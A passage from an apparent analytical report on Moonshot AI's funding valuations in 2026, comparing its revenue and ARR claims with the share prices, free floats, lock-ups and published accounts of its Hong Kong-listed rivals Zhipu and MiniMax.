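Moonshot can get around the limit by letting other companies run the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how K3's open weights turn outsiders' computing power into an advantage for Moonshot. This brings in revenue only if those companies pay Moonshot. Sacra says Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms, and Reuters reported in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3-related revenue. At 30%, a cloud company with $1 billion of K3 sales would pay Moonshot $300 million and cover the cost of the chips itself. Such income could justify a high multiple, but 30% was an opening position in negotiations, and there is no report that any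 of the three has agreed.

### Costs, customers and losses

These revenue figures don't show how much money Moonshot keeps after paying to serve its customers, and its gross margin is unknown. A company with an ARR of $1 billion could spend $300 million a year on serving its customers, or $1.1 billion. At MiniMax's gross margin, $1 billion of sales would leave $254 million to pay for research, staff and the next model.

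Subscriptions carry a particular risk because the price is fixed while the cost rises with use. A subscriber on the $19 plan who has K3 produce more than about 1.3 million tokens in a month pays less than an API customer would for the same output. Usage limits cap this cost, but agents working through long tasks can easily reach them. Losses could therefore grow even as subscription revenue rises.

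ARR also assumes that today's customers will stay. Kimi's monthly users fell by 55% to about 9 million by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained ground. Sacra points out that customers can change the model behind a product more easily than they can replace business software built into their work. A developer who uses Kimi through the API may be able to switch to a newer rival within days. Prepayments from business customers are some evidence of loyalty, but they may only reflect a shortage of computing power in the spring.

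Training costs come on top of serving costs. The September article in 钛媒体 argues that a model developer becomes self-sustaining only when one model earns enough to pay for the next, and that Moonshot still fills the gap with investors' money. It adds that Alibaba reportedly provides Moonshot with computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia processors. Alibaba is therefore a supplier as well as a shareholder and competitor, and Moonshot presumably pays it cloud fees with some of the money raised from Alibaba and other investors. The article's best evidence is that Moonshot began raising money at a $50 billion valuation as soon as it had closed a $3.5 billion round. But a company may raise money early simply because the price is good, so this does not prove that Moonshot was short of cash.

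### What only a prospectus can settle

Investors will look for recognised revenue, gross margin, customer retention and infrastructure spending, according to China Money Network. Audited revenue for 2025 would resolve several of the disputes above, including whether 20 days of K2.5 sales exceeded that year's total. The balance sheet would show how much customers had paid in advance, and the accounts should also give Moonshot's losses, training costs and payments to Alibaba.

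Retention and ARR are less certain, because accounting rules do not require companies to report either. If Moonshot uses ARR in its prospectus, investors will need to know which months' revenue it annualized and whether it included one-off projects.

Accounts through September 2026 would also test the $1 billion claim. If ARR rose steadily from June to August and then held, third-quarter revenue should be around $200 million. A much smaller number would suggest that the August figure came from a short peak after K3's launch. Checking the $2 billion target for December would require later accounts.

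## Share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax as a yardstick

Zhipu and MiniMax sell much the same thing as Moonshot, and their shares have been publicly traded since January 2026. Very few of those shares could trade in late March, when each company had a market capitalisation of roughly $40 billion. At $18 billion, Moonshot could easily have looked cheap to an investor by comparison, but both companies' share prices later collapsed.

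### The January listings

Zhipu listed on 8 January at HK$116.20 a share and raised HK$4.35 billion. MiniMax followed the next day at HK$165 and raised about $620 million, according to The Decoder's *Minimax stock doubles on Hong Kong debut*. Zhipu closed its first day up 13% at HK$131.50, while MiniMax closed up 109% at HK$345.

Members of the public ordered 1,159 times the number of Zhipu shares first set aside for them, and large investors ordered 15 times the number set aside for them, according to Zhipu's announcement of its allotment results. A quarter of the roughly 205,000 public applicants received any shares. These ratios overstate demand, because investors who expect to get a small fraction of their order have good reason to order more than they want.

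Zhipu's shares closed their first day above the offer price but must have fallen back to it at some point, because China International Capital Corporation, the bank responsible for steadying the price, bought 722,600 shares that day at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20. The bank had resold all of them by 2 February, at HK$190.70 to HK$262, according to a filing by Zhipu's listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

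At their first closing prices, Zhipu was worth about $7.4 billion and MiniMax about $14 billion.

### The surge in February and March

On 12 February Zhipu released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in its predecessor. The same day, the company raised its API prices by at least 30%, although competitors were cutting theirs. 曾 (2026), in *智谱冲击3000港元大关*, links these announcements to a one-day share price rise of 42.72%, which took Zhipu's market capitalisation above HK$320 billion ($41 billion). The rise probably came on 20 February, although 曾 dates it to the day of the release.

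The price increase mattered because it suggested that customers would pay more for a better model. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, later said the company had raised API prices by 83% over the first quarter while usage grew 400% (Sun, 2026, *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*). Demand was rising across the industry because agents such as OpenClaw use far more tokens than chatbots do.

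MiniMax's shares reached their highest price, HK$1,333, in March. Sun puts the company's peak market capitalisation at more than HK$380 billion ($49 billion). With about 314 million shares, MiniMax would have been worth HK$418 billion at HK$1,333, so Sun's figure is probably based on a closing price.

### Whether Moonshot's price followed

Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion in December, before either rival listed, and was seeking $18 billion by mid-March, 4.2 times as much. Between their first closing prices and late March, Zhipu's market capitalisation rose about 5.4-fold and MiniMax's almost threefold. Moonshot's increase falls between the two. Reporting on the January round, Wallstreetcn said investors had reassessed Moonshot because of how its rivals' shares had performed.

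The timing does not prove that the listings caused the increase in Moonshot's valuation, because Moonshot also released K2.5 on 27 January and its revenue reportedly surged. Growing use of agents could have raised Moonshot's valuation along with the share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax. With so few funding rounds to compare, almost any rising market would appear to lead Moonshot's valuation.

The January round is the best evidence of how the Zhipu and MiniMax listings affected Moonshot's valuation, because the valuation rose after the listings but before K2.5 came out. It rose only 12%, from $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion, and the higher figure may have been just an asking price. The jump to $10 billion came after K2.5. If Zhipu's biggest one-day rise was on 20 February, it came three days after Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was seeking $10 billion, so it could have helped Moonshot justify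 $18 billion but not $10 billion.

Between 29 May and 8 October, MiniMax lost 72% of its market capitalisation, and Zhipu lost about 65% from its high on 29 May. Moonshot's valuation rose from $20 billion to $50 billion over roughly the same period. The two listed companies' high share prices may have helped Moonshot in the spring, but it still raised money in the autumn after those prices had fallen.

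One reason may be that the three companies compete for the same customers. Zhipu's shares fell almost 30% in a day after Moonshot released K3, which suggests that investors expected Zhipu to lose customers to Moonshot. If so, a fall in the rivals' shares could be good news for Moonshot.

### How a small free float can raise a price

A company's free float is the part of its shares that holders are free to sell. It can be very small after an IPO, because cornerstone investors, and usually founders and early investors, agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell.

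Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and 200 possible investors, each willing to own up to ten. The most pessimistic investor thinks a share is worth $1, the next $2, and so on up to $200. The shares go to the most optimistic investors first until all are sold, and the price is what the last buyer will pay.

| Shares free to trade | Buyers needed | Price per share | Implied value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
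| 30 (3%) | 3 | $198 | $198,000 |
| 90 (9%) | 9 | $192 | $192,000 |
| 500 (50%) | 50 | $151 | $151,000 |
| 1,000 (100%) | 100 | $101 | $101,000 |

With a 3% float, three of the 200 investors set the value of the whole company at almost twice what it would be if every share could trade, even if nobody changes their opinion. The effect is larger when investors disagree more. If all their estimates lay between $95 and $105, the float would hardly matter, but investors disagree a great deal about what a young AI company is worth.

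Pessimists can push a price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But they need shareholders willing to lend, and a small float leaves few shares to borrow.

Zhipu's real float was close to the first row of the example. After the banks used their option to sell extra shares in February, its share capital consisted of the following:

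| Type of share | Number | Part of the company | Free to trade in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted mainland shares | 224.5 million | 50.4% | No |
| Listed shares of earlier investors | 178.3 million | 40.0% | From January 2027 |
| Cornerstone investors' shares | 25.7 million | 5.8% | From 8 July 2026 |
| Other shares sold in the IPO | 17.4 million | 3.9% | From early 2026 |

Before the banks used the option, only 11.7 million shares, or 2.67% of the company, were free to trade. Some reports were still using that figure in July. Zhipu warned investors in its allotment announcement that the price could move substantially even if few shares traded. About a third of the IPO shares went to cornerstone investors with links to existing shareholders, so fewer outsiders helped set the price than the offering's size suggests.

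The exchange's rule on public ownership did not prevent this. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) confirms that Zhipu met the requirement for the public to hold at least 10% of its listed class of shares, although the 11.7 million free shares were only 5.4% of that class. The requirement must therefore count some shares that their owners could not yet sell.

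MiniMax's float was probably larger, though still small. It raised HK$4.8 billion at HK$165 a share, which works out to about 29 million shares, or 9% of the company. Cornerstone investors, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, held some of those shares, so less than 9% was free to trade unless some earlier investors had no lock-up.

When Zhipu was valued at $40 billion in March, only about $1.6 billion of its shares could be freely traded. An investor who used Zhipu's valuation to judge Moonshot's $18 billion valuation was therefore relying on a price set by trading in those shares alone. Zhipu's other shareholders might have sold at that price if they had been allowed to, which would have lowered it.

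### The case for scarcity and the case for growth

Many analysts thought investors were paying extra because there were so few listed model developers to buy. A UBS analyst attributed Zhipu's high valuation to the "scarcity" of such companies worldwide, low liquidity and lock-ups that had not yet ended, according to Securities Times' *智谱市值破万亿港元 国产大模型获稀缺性溢价* (2026). Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm 汇生国际资本, said in 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调* (2026) that Hong Kong used to lack Chinese model developers to invest in, and that the market would pay "a relatively high price for that status".

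A fund that wanted to invest specifically in independent Chinese language-model developers had two stocks to choose from, Zhipu and MiniMax. Large companies such as Alibaba also build models, but most of their value comes from other businesses. On 8 June both Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, so funds that track the index had to buy their shares whatever the price. Zhipu also became available that day to mainland investors through Stock Connect, the trading link with Hong Kong. By 18 June these investors had bought a net total of more than HK$5 billion of its shares, according to 曾. At the prices then, that was very roughly a fifth of the shares free to trade.

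Valuations also seem hard to explain without such a premium. Lee calculated in *From scarcity to execution* that Zhipu, at its high in May, was worth more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue.

Others thought investors were paying mainly for growth. In January, HSBC analysts wrote that they "see strong demand for AI" and pointed to the companies' rapidly rising revenue, according to Xu in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*. JPMorgan noted that Zhipu had doubled its API prices in 2026 and still sold more. It expected that what a company could charge would increasingly depend on the quality of its models. In June, the Chinese broker Orient Securities said that Zhipu's new GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the world's top three for coding, according to 21世纪经济报道's *智谱盘中狂飙超40%，市值破万亿港元，年内已涨超20倍* (2026).

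Zhipu's float was about the same in February as in June, yet its share price rose many times over. The small float therefore cannot explain the rise by itself, which supports the growth case. Something must have made buyers more optimistic, and new models and higher prices are the obvious candidates. The small float probably increased the effect of each piece of good news on the share price.

However, growth alone does not justify the highest prices. China Merchants Securities forecast that Zhipu's revenue would reach about 15 billion yuan in 2028, some 20 times its 2025 figure. Even if that forecast is right, Zhipu's market capitalisation at the close on 22 June was more than 60 times its 2028 revenue.

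### What happened when the lock-ups ended

If a shortage of shares was holding the price up, the price should have fallen when the first lock-ups ended in July and more shares became available, or earlier, since investors knew the dates in advance.

The approaching end of the lock-ups seemed at first to push both share prices down. On 29 May Zhipu reached HK$1,993 during the day and MiniMax closed at HK$840. By 12 June they had fallen 45% and 53%, to HK$1,097 and HK$396, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The Hang Seng Tech Index had lost only 8.4% in a month, so the wider market explains little of this. But both companies had also just announced plans to sell shares on the mainland, and SpaceX's IPO was competing for investors' money. Lee thinks blaming the lock-ups oversimplifies the fall, because investors were also reconsidering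 how long the companies would take to make a profit.

Zhipu's share price then nearly tripled before the lock-up ended, from HK$1,061 on 11 June to HK$2,980 during trading on 22 June, helped by GLM-5.2, the mainland buying and quick progress towards its Shanghai listing. It closed that day at HK$2,410. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the company's market value had passed HK$1 trillion, and 曾 noted that it was worth about as much as three Meituans. HSBC warned that the larger float in July could hold the price down.

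Zhipu's share price had dropped to HK$1,610 by 7 July. The next day, cornerstone investors became free to sell 25.7 million shares, and the price rose by 13%. 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) reported that the float had grown to 3.2 times its previous size. That figure is based on the 2.67% float at the IPO. Measured from 3.9%, the float grew about 2.5-fold. Holders of nearly 70% of the newly released shares said they would keep them, which would leave only about 8 million more shares for sale.

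A better test came that evening, when Zhipu offered up to 19.8 million new shares, more than its entire float before July. Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026) gives the price as HK$1,588, 13% below the market, for a total of HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). The later increase in Zhipu's number of shares suggests that the sale went through. If a handful of optimists had been setting the price, Zhipu should have struggled to raise that much from professional investors at such a small discount. This is good evidence that demand in early July went well beyond the few people who had been trading the stock.

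Moonshot released K3 about a week later, and by 8 October Zhipu's shares were at HK$643, 60% below what those buyers had paid.

MiniMax had a much larger release of shares than Zhipu. On 9 July about 49% of the company became free to sell, including stakes of some pre-IPO investors, according to 鲍 in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*. Even so, MiniMax's shares fell less between 8 July and 8 October, by about 43% compared with 65% for Zhipu. Investors may have reacted early, since MiniMax had already lost more than half its value in the six weeks before the release. The July evidence suggests that the float had some effect on both prices, but that effect cannot be separated from other influences.

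Scarcity also declined as 20 specialist technology companies listed in Hong Kong under the exchange's Chapter 18C in the first nine months of the year. Moonshot, Kling AI and 01.AI, another Chinese model developer, were planning to list there too. Huang said investors now had a choice. He expected the premium to survive only for developers with customers around the world and a realistic prospect of lasting profits, a group he thought Moonshot could join.

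### Prices to early December

Both stocks kept falling through most of the autumn. On 27 November Zhipu was at HK$350.40 and MiniMax at HK$111.20, even after each had gained more than 18% in a day, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026).

MiniMax's shares recovered somewhat after it released its M4 model on 3 December, closing up more than 19% that day, according to 马's *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (2026). The next morning MiniMax rose as much as 48% and Zhipu 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Both lost most of those gains within hours and closed up about 17% and 2% respectively, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026). M4 runs on Huawei and Alibaba chips, which may have helped, since 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) noted that investors were worried about a shortage of computing power for Chinese models.

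Share prices this far apart are comparable only if neither company has split its shares. In a two-for-one split, for example, each share becomes two and the price halves, although nobody has lost anything. Dividing market capitalisation by share price shows whether that happened:

- Zhipu had 446 million shares in June and 488 million in October.
- MiniMax had 314 million in June and 353 million in October.

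Share-count increases of 9% and 12% are consistent with sales of new shares and are much too small for a normal split. MiniMax still had 353 million shares in December, judging from the price and market capitalisation in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (伊, 2026). Zhipu's November value below assumes that its share count had not changed since October.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu share price | Zhipu market cap | MiniMax share price | MiniMax market cap | Moonshot valuation |
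|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | HK$131.50 | $7.4 billion | HK$345 | $14 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Late March | About HK$700 | $40 billion | About HK$1,000 | $40 billion | $18 billion, sought |
| 29 May | HK$1,993 (day's high) | $114 billion | HK$840 | $34 billion | $20 billion |
| 12 June | HK$1,097 | $63 billion | HK$396 | $16 billion | $30 billion, sought |
| 8 July | HK$1,825 | $104 billion | About HK$362 | $15 billion | $31.5 billion, sought |
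| 8 October | HK$643 | $40 billion | HK$207.20 | $9.4 billion | $50 billion |
| 27 November | HK$350.40 | $22 billion | HK$111.20 | $5.0 billion | $50 billion |
| 4 December | – | – | About HK$156 | $7.1 billion | $50 billion |

Dollar values are converted at HK$7.80 to the US dollar. Zhipu was worth $138 billion at the close on 22 June, which falls between two of the dates in the table.

### What the falls imply for $18 billion and $50 billion

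In March, Moonshot's $18 billion valuation was less than half the market capitalisation of either Zhipu or MiniMax. By 27 November, $18 billion was about 80% of Zhipu's market capitalisation and more than three and a half times MiniMax's. Moonshot no longer looked cheap by comparison, as it had when its rivals were valued at $40 billion.

If Moonshot's value had moved in line with Zhipu's from late March, $18 billion would have fallen to about $10 billion by 27 November, or to about $2.3 billion if it had moved in line with MiniMax's. The two rivals were a poor yardstick because they were worth about the same in March, but eight months later Zhipu was worth more than four times as much as MiniMax. Moonshot's ARR had also grown tenfold by August, so there was little reason for its value to track either of them.

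The $50 billion valuation looks more vulnerable. On 8 October, two days after news that the round had closed, it was about equal to the combined market capitalisation of Zhipu and MiniMax. By 27 November both stocks had fallen by about 46%, which left the $50 billion valuation at nearly twice their total. The same fall would have cut Moonshot's valuation to about $27 billion.

At a valuation of $27 billion, investors from the last round would have lost almost half their money on paper. Those who bought in May at $20 billion would still have been up about a fifth, because their share price had more than doubled by October. The slump in public markets therefore hurts the last investors much more than those who paid close to the March price.

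Moonshot's IPO may not give a much more reliable price at first. At the reported size, the company would be selling only about 6% to 9% of its shares. If cornerstone investors took 69% of the offering, as they did in Zhipu's, and earlier shareholders accepted lock-ups, only about 2% to 3% of Moonshot's shares would be free to trade on the first day.

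## Published accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

The published accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax, Moonshot's two listed rivals, are the closest audited evidence of what a business like Moonshot's earns and spends. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which covers Zhipu, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

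The accounts for the first half of 2026 come from Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same title (2026). Z.AI is the new name of Zhipu's listed company. The half-year figures are unaudited, though Ernst & Young reviewed MiniMax's, which is a lighter check than an audit. Zhipu reports in yuan, and this report converts its figures at 6.72 to the dollar, the rate Mo and Baptista used at the end of August in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

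| $ million | Zhipu 2024 | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu first half 2026 | MiniMax 2024 | MiniMax 2025 | MiniMax first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46 | 108 | 142 | 31 | 79 | 117 |
| Cost of sales | 20 | 64 | 105 | 27 | 59 | 96 |
| Gross margin | 56.3% | 41.0% | 26.4% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research spending | 327 | 473 | 317 | 189 | 253 | 297 |
| Net loss | 440 | 702 | 308 | 465 | 1,872 | 358 |
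| Adjusted loss | 367 | 474 | 292 | 244 | 251 | 293 |
| Cash at period end | 338 | 336 | 594 | 881 | 1,050 | 1,323 |

MiniMax's cash includes money in investment products, while Zhipu's leaves out about $75 million of short-term investments.

In the first half of 2026 Zhipu spent $3.26 for every dollar of revenue: 74 cents on providing its services, $2.23 on research and the rest on marketing and administration. MiniMax spent $3.86. In 2025 the figures were higher, at $6.22 for Zhipu and $5.07 for MiniMax.

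MiniMax's gross margin nearly halved in the first half of 2026, to 17.9% from about 34% in the second half of 2025. The 34% figure is calculated by subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year. MiniMax presents its margin as improving by comparing the 17.9% with 12.1% in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's overall margin also fell, from about 38% to 26%, because low-margin cloud services replaced high-margin installations. The margin on its cloud services rose slightly, from about 22% to 24.6%.

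### Computing costs

Neither company's half-year results give a total for computing, but their payrolls can be used to estimate a minimum. Zhipu paid its staff $72 million in six months and MiniMax $69 million. Even if every employee had worked in research, 77% of each company's research spending would have gone on something else. Research spending plus the cost of sales, minus the whole payroll, comes to at least $350 million at Zhipu and $324 million at MiniMax. Computing power must make up most of that, since both companies attribute the growth in their research spending to training models.

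Zhipu also reported that its cloud revenue per yuan spent on computing, including both training and serving customers, rose about 14-fold in a year. Cloud revenue itself rose 28-fold, so computing spending roughly doubled.

At the end of June, Zhipu had prepaid about $185 million, mainly for computing, up from $17 million in December. It will record that money as a cost only when it uses the service. It also owed suppliers $212 million for computing it had already used, about twice as much as in December.

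### Why MiniMax lost $1.9 billion on paper

MiniMax's net loss for 2025 was almost 24 times its revenue, and 85% of that loss was an accounting charge on preferred shares. Before the listing, investors could require MiniMax to buy back their preferred shares in some circumstances, so accounting rules treated the shares as debt. MiniMax had to revalue that debt whenever the shares' estimated value changed.

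A higher valuation increased the loss MiniMax recorded. For example, if a fund paid $100 million for preferred shares and a later valuation made them worth $250 million, the company's debt would rise by $150 million and it would record a loss of the same amount, without paying out any cash.

In 2025 this charge was $1,590 million. Excluding it, along with $24 million of share-based pay and $7 million of listing expenses, gives the adjusted loss of $251 million. When MiniMax listed on 9 January, the preferred shares converted into ordinary ones, which removed a debt of about $3.6 billion. The charge for the first half of 2026 was $31 million. Zhipu had a similar but smaller charge of about $139 million in 2025.

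The adjusted loss is the better guide to how much cash the businesses use, but it makes them look slightly better than they are because it leaves out staff pay in shares. Such pay uses no cash but dilutes the other shareholders.

The end of these charges also distorts comparisons between years. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's net loss fell by 12% and MiniMax's by 11%, but Zhipu's adjusted loss rose by 12% and MiniMax's more than doubled. The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* put Zhipu's smaller net loss in its headline.

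Moonshot's prospectus may contain a much larger charge of this kind. If preferred shares made up half of the company when it was valued at $4.3 billion in December 2025, and their price then rose fivefold, Moonshot would report a loss of $8.6 billion on those shares alone under MiniMax's accounting treatment. The actual figure will depend on its investors' rights and when they gave them up, which the move out of the Cayman Islands may have changed.

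### Two businesses that grew more alike

Until 2026 Zhipu mainly sold models to Chinese organisations that wanted to run them on their own servers, often to keep their data in-house. Mo and Chen (2026) described this as Zhipu's core business when the company reported its 2025 results, and it brought in 74% of revenue that year. These projects had gross margins of 49%, compared with 19% for cloud services, but each project needed its own delivery work.

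Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers launched in 2025, had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of those results. The plan and API sales shifted the company's revenue toward cloud services, which made up 86.5% of the total in the first half of 2026, while the share from installations fell to 13.5%. Zhipu said it had become more selective about projects and that some customers had moved to its cloud.

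MiniMax started with consumer apps, most of them used abroad. Its products include Hailuo AI, which generates video, and Talkie and Xingye, in which people chat with AI characters. Apps and similar products earned 67% of its revenue in 2025, and 73% of revenue came from outside mainland China. By the first half of 2026, 63% of revenue came from its platform for developers and businesses. Sales in mainland China had grown more than fivefold in a year, which cut the overseas share to 61%.

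Zhipu argues that the shift to the cloud gives it predictable, recurring revenue, but its accounts only partly support this. It recorded 90% of its first-half revenue at a point in time and 10% over a period. Companies usually record subscriptions over a period, and if Zhipu does the same, most of its cloud revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can stop at any time. MiniMax recorded 29% of its revenue over a period.

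Moonshot earned more than 70% of its revenue from its API in June, a share between MiniMax's 63% and Zhipu's 86.5%. Like MiniMax, it sells consumer subscriptions, earns much of its revenue abroad and has no large business installing models for Chinese organisations.

On balance, Moonshot looks more like the Zhipu of 2026 than like MiniMax. Moonshot and Zhipu both depend on one main line of large open-weight models, sell them chiefly for coding and agents, and charge more than some Chinese suppliers. MiniMax spreads its work across language, video, speech and music, and earned over a third of its revenue from products in the first half. Zhipu's 2025 accounts are not a good comparison, however, because installations dominated them. Zhipu's cloud margin is more relevant to Moonshot's costs than its overall margin is.

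### Higher prices at Zhipu, low prices at MiniMax

Zhipu raised its API prices in early 2026. It also raised the price of its Coding Plan by 30% in February and ended discounts for new subscribers. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and the end of August. Over those eight months, use of its platform grew more than 40-fold and use of the Coding Plan more than 23-fold.

Multiplying the two increases gives an 80-fold rise in revenue, which cannot be right. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Zhipu's managers put ARR at $1.6 billion in August. They calculated it as that month's revenue times twelve, which implies revenue of about 900 million yuan for the month. If revenue had risen 80-fold, it would have started the year at about 11 million yuan a month, but the cloud business had averaged 27 million a month in the second half of 2025.

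Zhipu must therefore have earned less than the average API price on much of the new use. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for any amount of use within their limits, and in August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

Zhipu's claim that its cost per token had fallen by 80% since January is also hard to reconcile with its accounts. If that reduction had applied to all its traffic while prices doubled, its cloud margin would have been above 90%, but it reported 24.6% for the first half. Some of the reduction may have come after June, or only on certain chips and models. Second-half results should show how much of it appears in the accounts.

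Still, the higher prices did not drive customers away. Cloud revenue in the first half was five times that of the previous six months.

MiniMax competed on low prices. It advertised that its M2.5 model, released in February, could run for an hour at 100 tokens a second for one dollar, or about $2.80 per million tokens. The same output would cost $5.40 at Kimi K3's list price, though K3 is a larger model and came out five months later. MiniMax also wrote that $10,000 would keep four agents running for a year. At a dollar an hour, that sum would pay for little more than one, so MiniMax was presumably assuming a slower speed.

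After the release, average daily use of MiniMax's text models in February was more than six times December's level. The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributed the half-year growth to demand for low-cost models. Revenue from MiniMax's platform was 4.4 times that of the previous six months, close to the fivefold growth of Zhipu's cloud business. The two companies' opposite pricing policies had produced similar growth by June, when demand for agents was lifting the whole industry.

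MiniMax's margin fell sharply, while Zhipu's cloud margin rose slightly. Low prices are a plausible cause of MiniMax's fall, but its sales were also moving from apps to model access, which may be less profitable. MiniMax's half-year accounts do not divide gross profit between apps and model access.

Zhipu then pulled ahead as its ARR rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August. K3's release in July had raised fears that Zhipu would lose customers to Moonshot, but both companies reported rapid growth over the following weeks.

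### Revenue multiples in March and at the latest prices

In late March Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth about $40 billion, which was 371 times Zhipu's revenue for 2025, the latest full year, and 506 times MiniMax's. MiniMax's ratio had risen considerably during the month. Its shares closed at HK$821 on 3 March, according to Liu (2026), in *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. At that price the company was worth about 418 times its 2025 revenue.

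Multiples based on ARR are lower. MiniMax's ARR had passed $150 million by February, according to Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Earnings Call Transcripts*. Doubling Zhipu's first-half revenue gives an annualized figure of $284 million. Because sales were accelerating, the true rate at the end of March, the midpoint of that period, was probably lower.

| Company and date | Value | Multiple of reported revenue | Multiple of ARR |
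|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, late March | $40 billion | 371 | At least 141 (estimate) |
| MiniMax, late March | $40 billion | 506 | Up to 267 |
| Moonshot, March | $18 billion, sought | Over 2,000 (estimate) | 180 |
| Zhipu, 27 November | $22 billion | 99 | 14 |
| MiniMax, 4 December | $7.1 billion | 43 | 30 (half-year revenue doubled) |
| Moonshot, October | $50 billion | – | 50 |

The March rows use 2025 revenue, and the later rows use revenue for the twelve months to June 2026. Moonshot's March row uses $8.3 million, the rough upper limit on its 2025 revenue.

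Moonshot's asking price of $18 billion in March was within the range implied by its rivals' multiples of ARR, which would have valued it at roughly $14 billion to $27 billion. The price looked expensive against their multiples of 2025 revenue, which would have put Moonshot's value at only $3 billion to $4 billion.

ARR is a fairer measure here than 2025 revenue, because Moonshot's business hardly existed that year, but nobody had audited the ARR figures. The comparison therefore suggests only that the price Moonshot sought in March was in line with the high prices investors were paying for its rivals.

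In late November, Zhipu's valuation was 99 times its reported revenue and 14 times its August ARR. Mo and Baptista reported that J.P. Morgan forecast 2026 revenue of 5 billion yuan ($744 million), which gives a multiple of about 30. That forecast looks cautious, because Zhipu's revenue for the year would be about 6 billion yuan if it kept selling at August's rate until December.

Moonshot's $50 billion valuation also looked ordinary when investors were negotiating it. On 31 August Zhipu was worth HK$556.4 billion, Huxiu reported, or about 45 times its August ARR, compared with 50 times for Moonshot. Zhipu's multiple then fell by more than two thirds in three months. At Zhipu's late-November multiple, Moonshot, with $1 billion of ARR, would be worth about $14 billion, less than the valuation it sought in March. This assumes that neither company's ARR has changed since August, which is unlikely,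 and that Moonshot deserves no premium for growing faster.

### What the accounts suggest about Moonshot

The accounts are most useful for estimating Moonshot's losses. Zhipu and MiniMax seem to spend about the same amount to train a competitive model. At the first half's pace, each would spend roughly $600 million a year on research. With $1 billion of revenue and a gross margin between MiniMax's 17.9% and Zhipu's cloud margin of 24.6%, Moonshot would have $180 million to $250 million left after serving its customers. If it also spent about $600 million on research, it would lose some $350 million to $450 million a year before marketing and administration costs.

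Moonshot's research may well cost more. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Zhipu's GLM-5, although training costs also depend on the amount of training data and the number of parameters active at once.

Faster sales alone would not close the gap at these margins. At its August ARR and first-half cloud margin, Zhipu would earn about $390 million a year in gross profit, well below its research spending. It would need a margin of around 40% to cover research, and about 45% to cover marketing and administration too. J.P. Morgan expected Zhipu to make an adjusted profit by 2028.

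Future losses may also be larger than past ones. In July Zhipu raised about 14 times its first-half adjusted loss by selling new shares. MiniMax raised about $2 billion, or seven times its first-half adjusted loss, from new shares and convertible bonds. Companies rarely raise that much to keep spending at the same rate, and Moonshot's $3.5 billion July round suggests it also plans to spend more.

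MiniMax's bonds fall due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. The shares were at about HK$156 in early December. At that price, holders would do better to ask for their money back, which would cost MiniMax about $830 million.

Moonshot's margin could be higher or lower than its rivals'. Customers pay more than three times as much for K3's output as for GLM-5.2's, but this raises Moonshot's margin only if K3 is not proportionately more expensive to run. Moonshot also has to serve free users of its chatbot. Zhipu has moved much of its service to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, so a company using different hardware may have different costs.

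The accounts are even less of a guide to Moonshot's customers. No single customer provided more than 10% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, but that was before its cloud business began growing rapidly. Since January, daily use by its ten largest customers has risen 98-fold, more than twice as fast as use of the platform as a whole. Some of that gap is inevitable, since the customers whose use grew fastest are likely to be among the largest now, but Zhipu may also have become more dependent on a few big buyers. Moonshot's revenue could be even more concentrated, given reports of business customers committing tens of millions of dollars each.

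A listing should at least reveal more about Moonshot's dealings with Alibaba, its shareholder and supplier. MiniMax, in which Alibaba also invested, has to set yearly limits on such dealings. In August it announced revised limits on its purchases from Alibaba's cloud business, in *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, and called a shareholders' meeting to vote on them. Hong Kong's rules generally cover dealings with shareholders who own at least 10% of a company. If Alibaba still owns that much of Moonshot when it lists, investors should be able to see how much of Moonshot's computing bill goes to Alibaba.

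## Model tests, usage data and claims of copying from rivals

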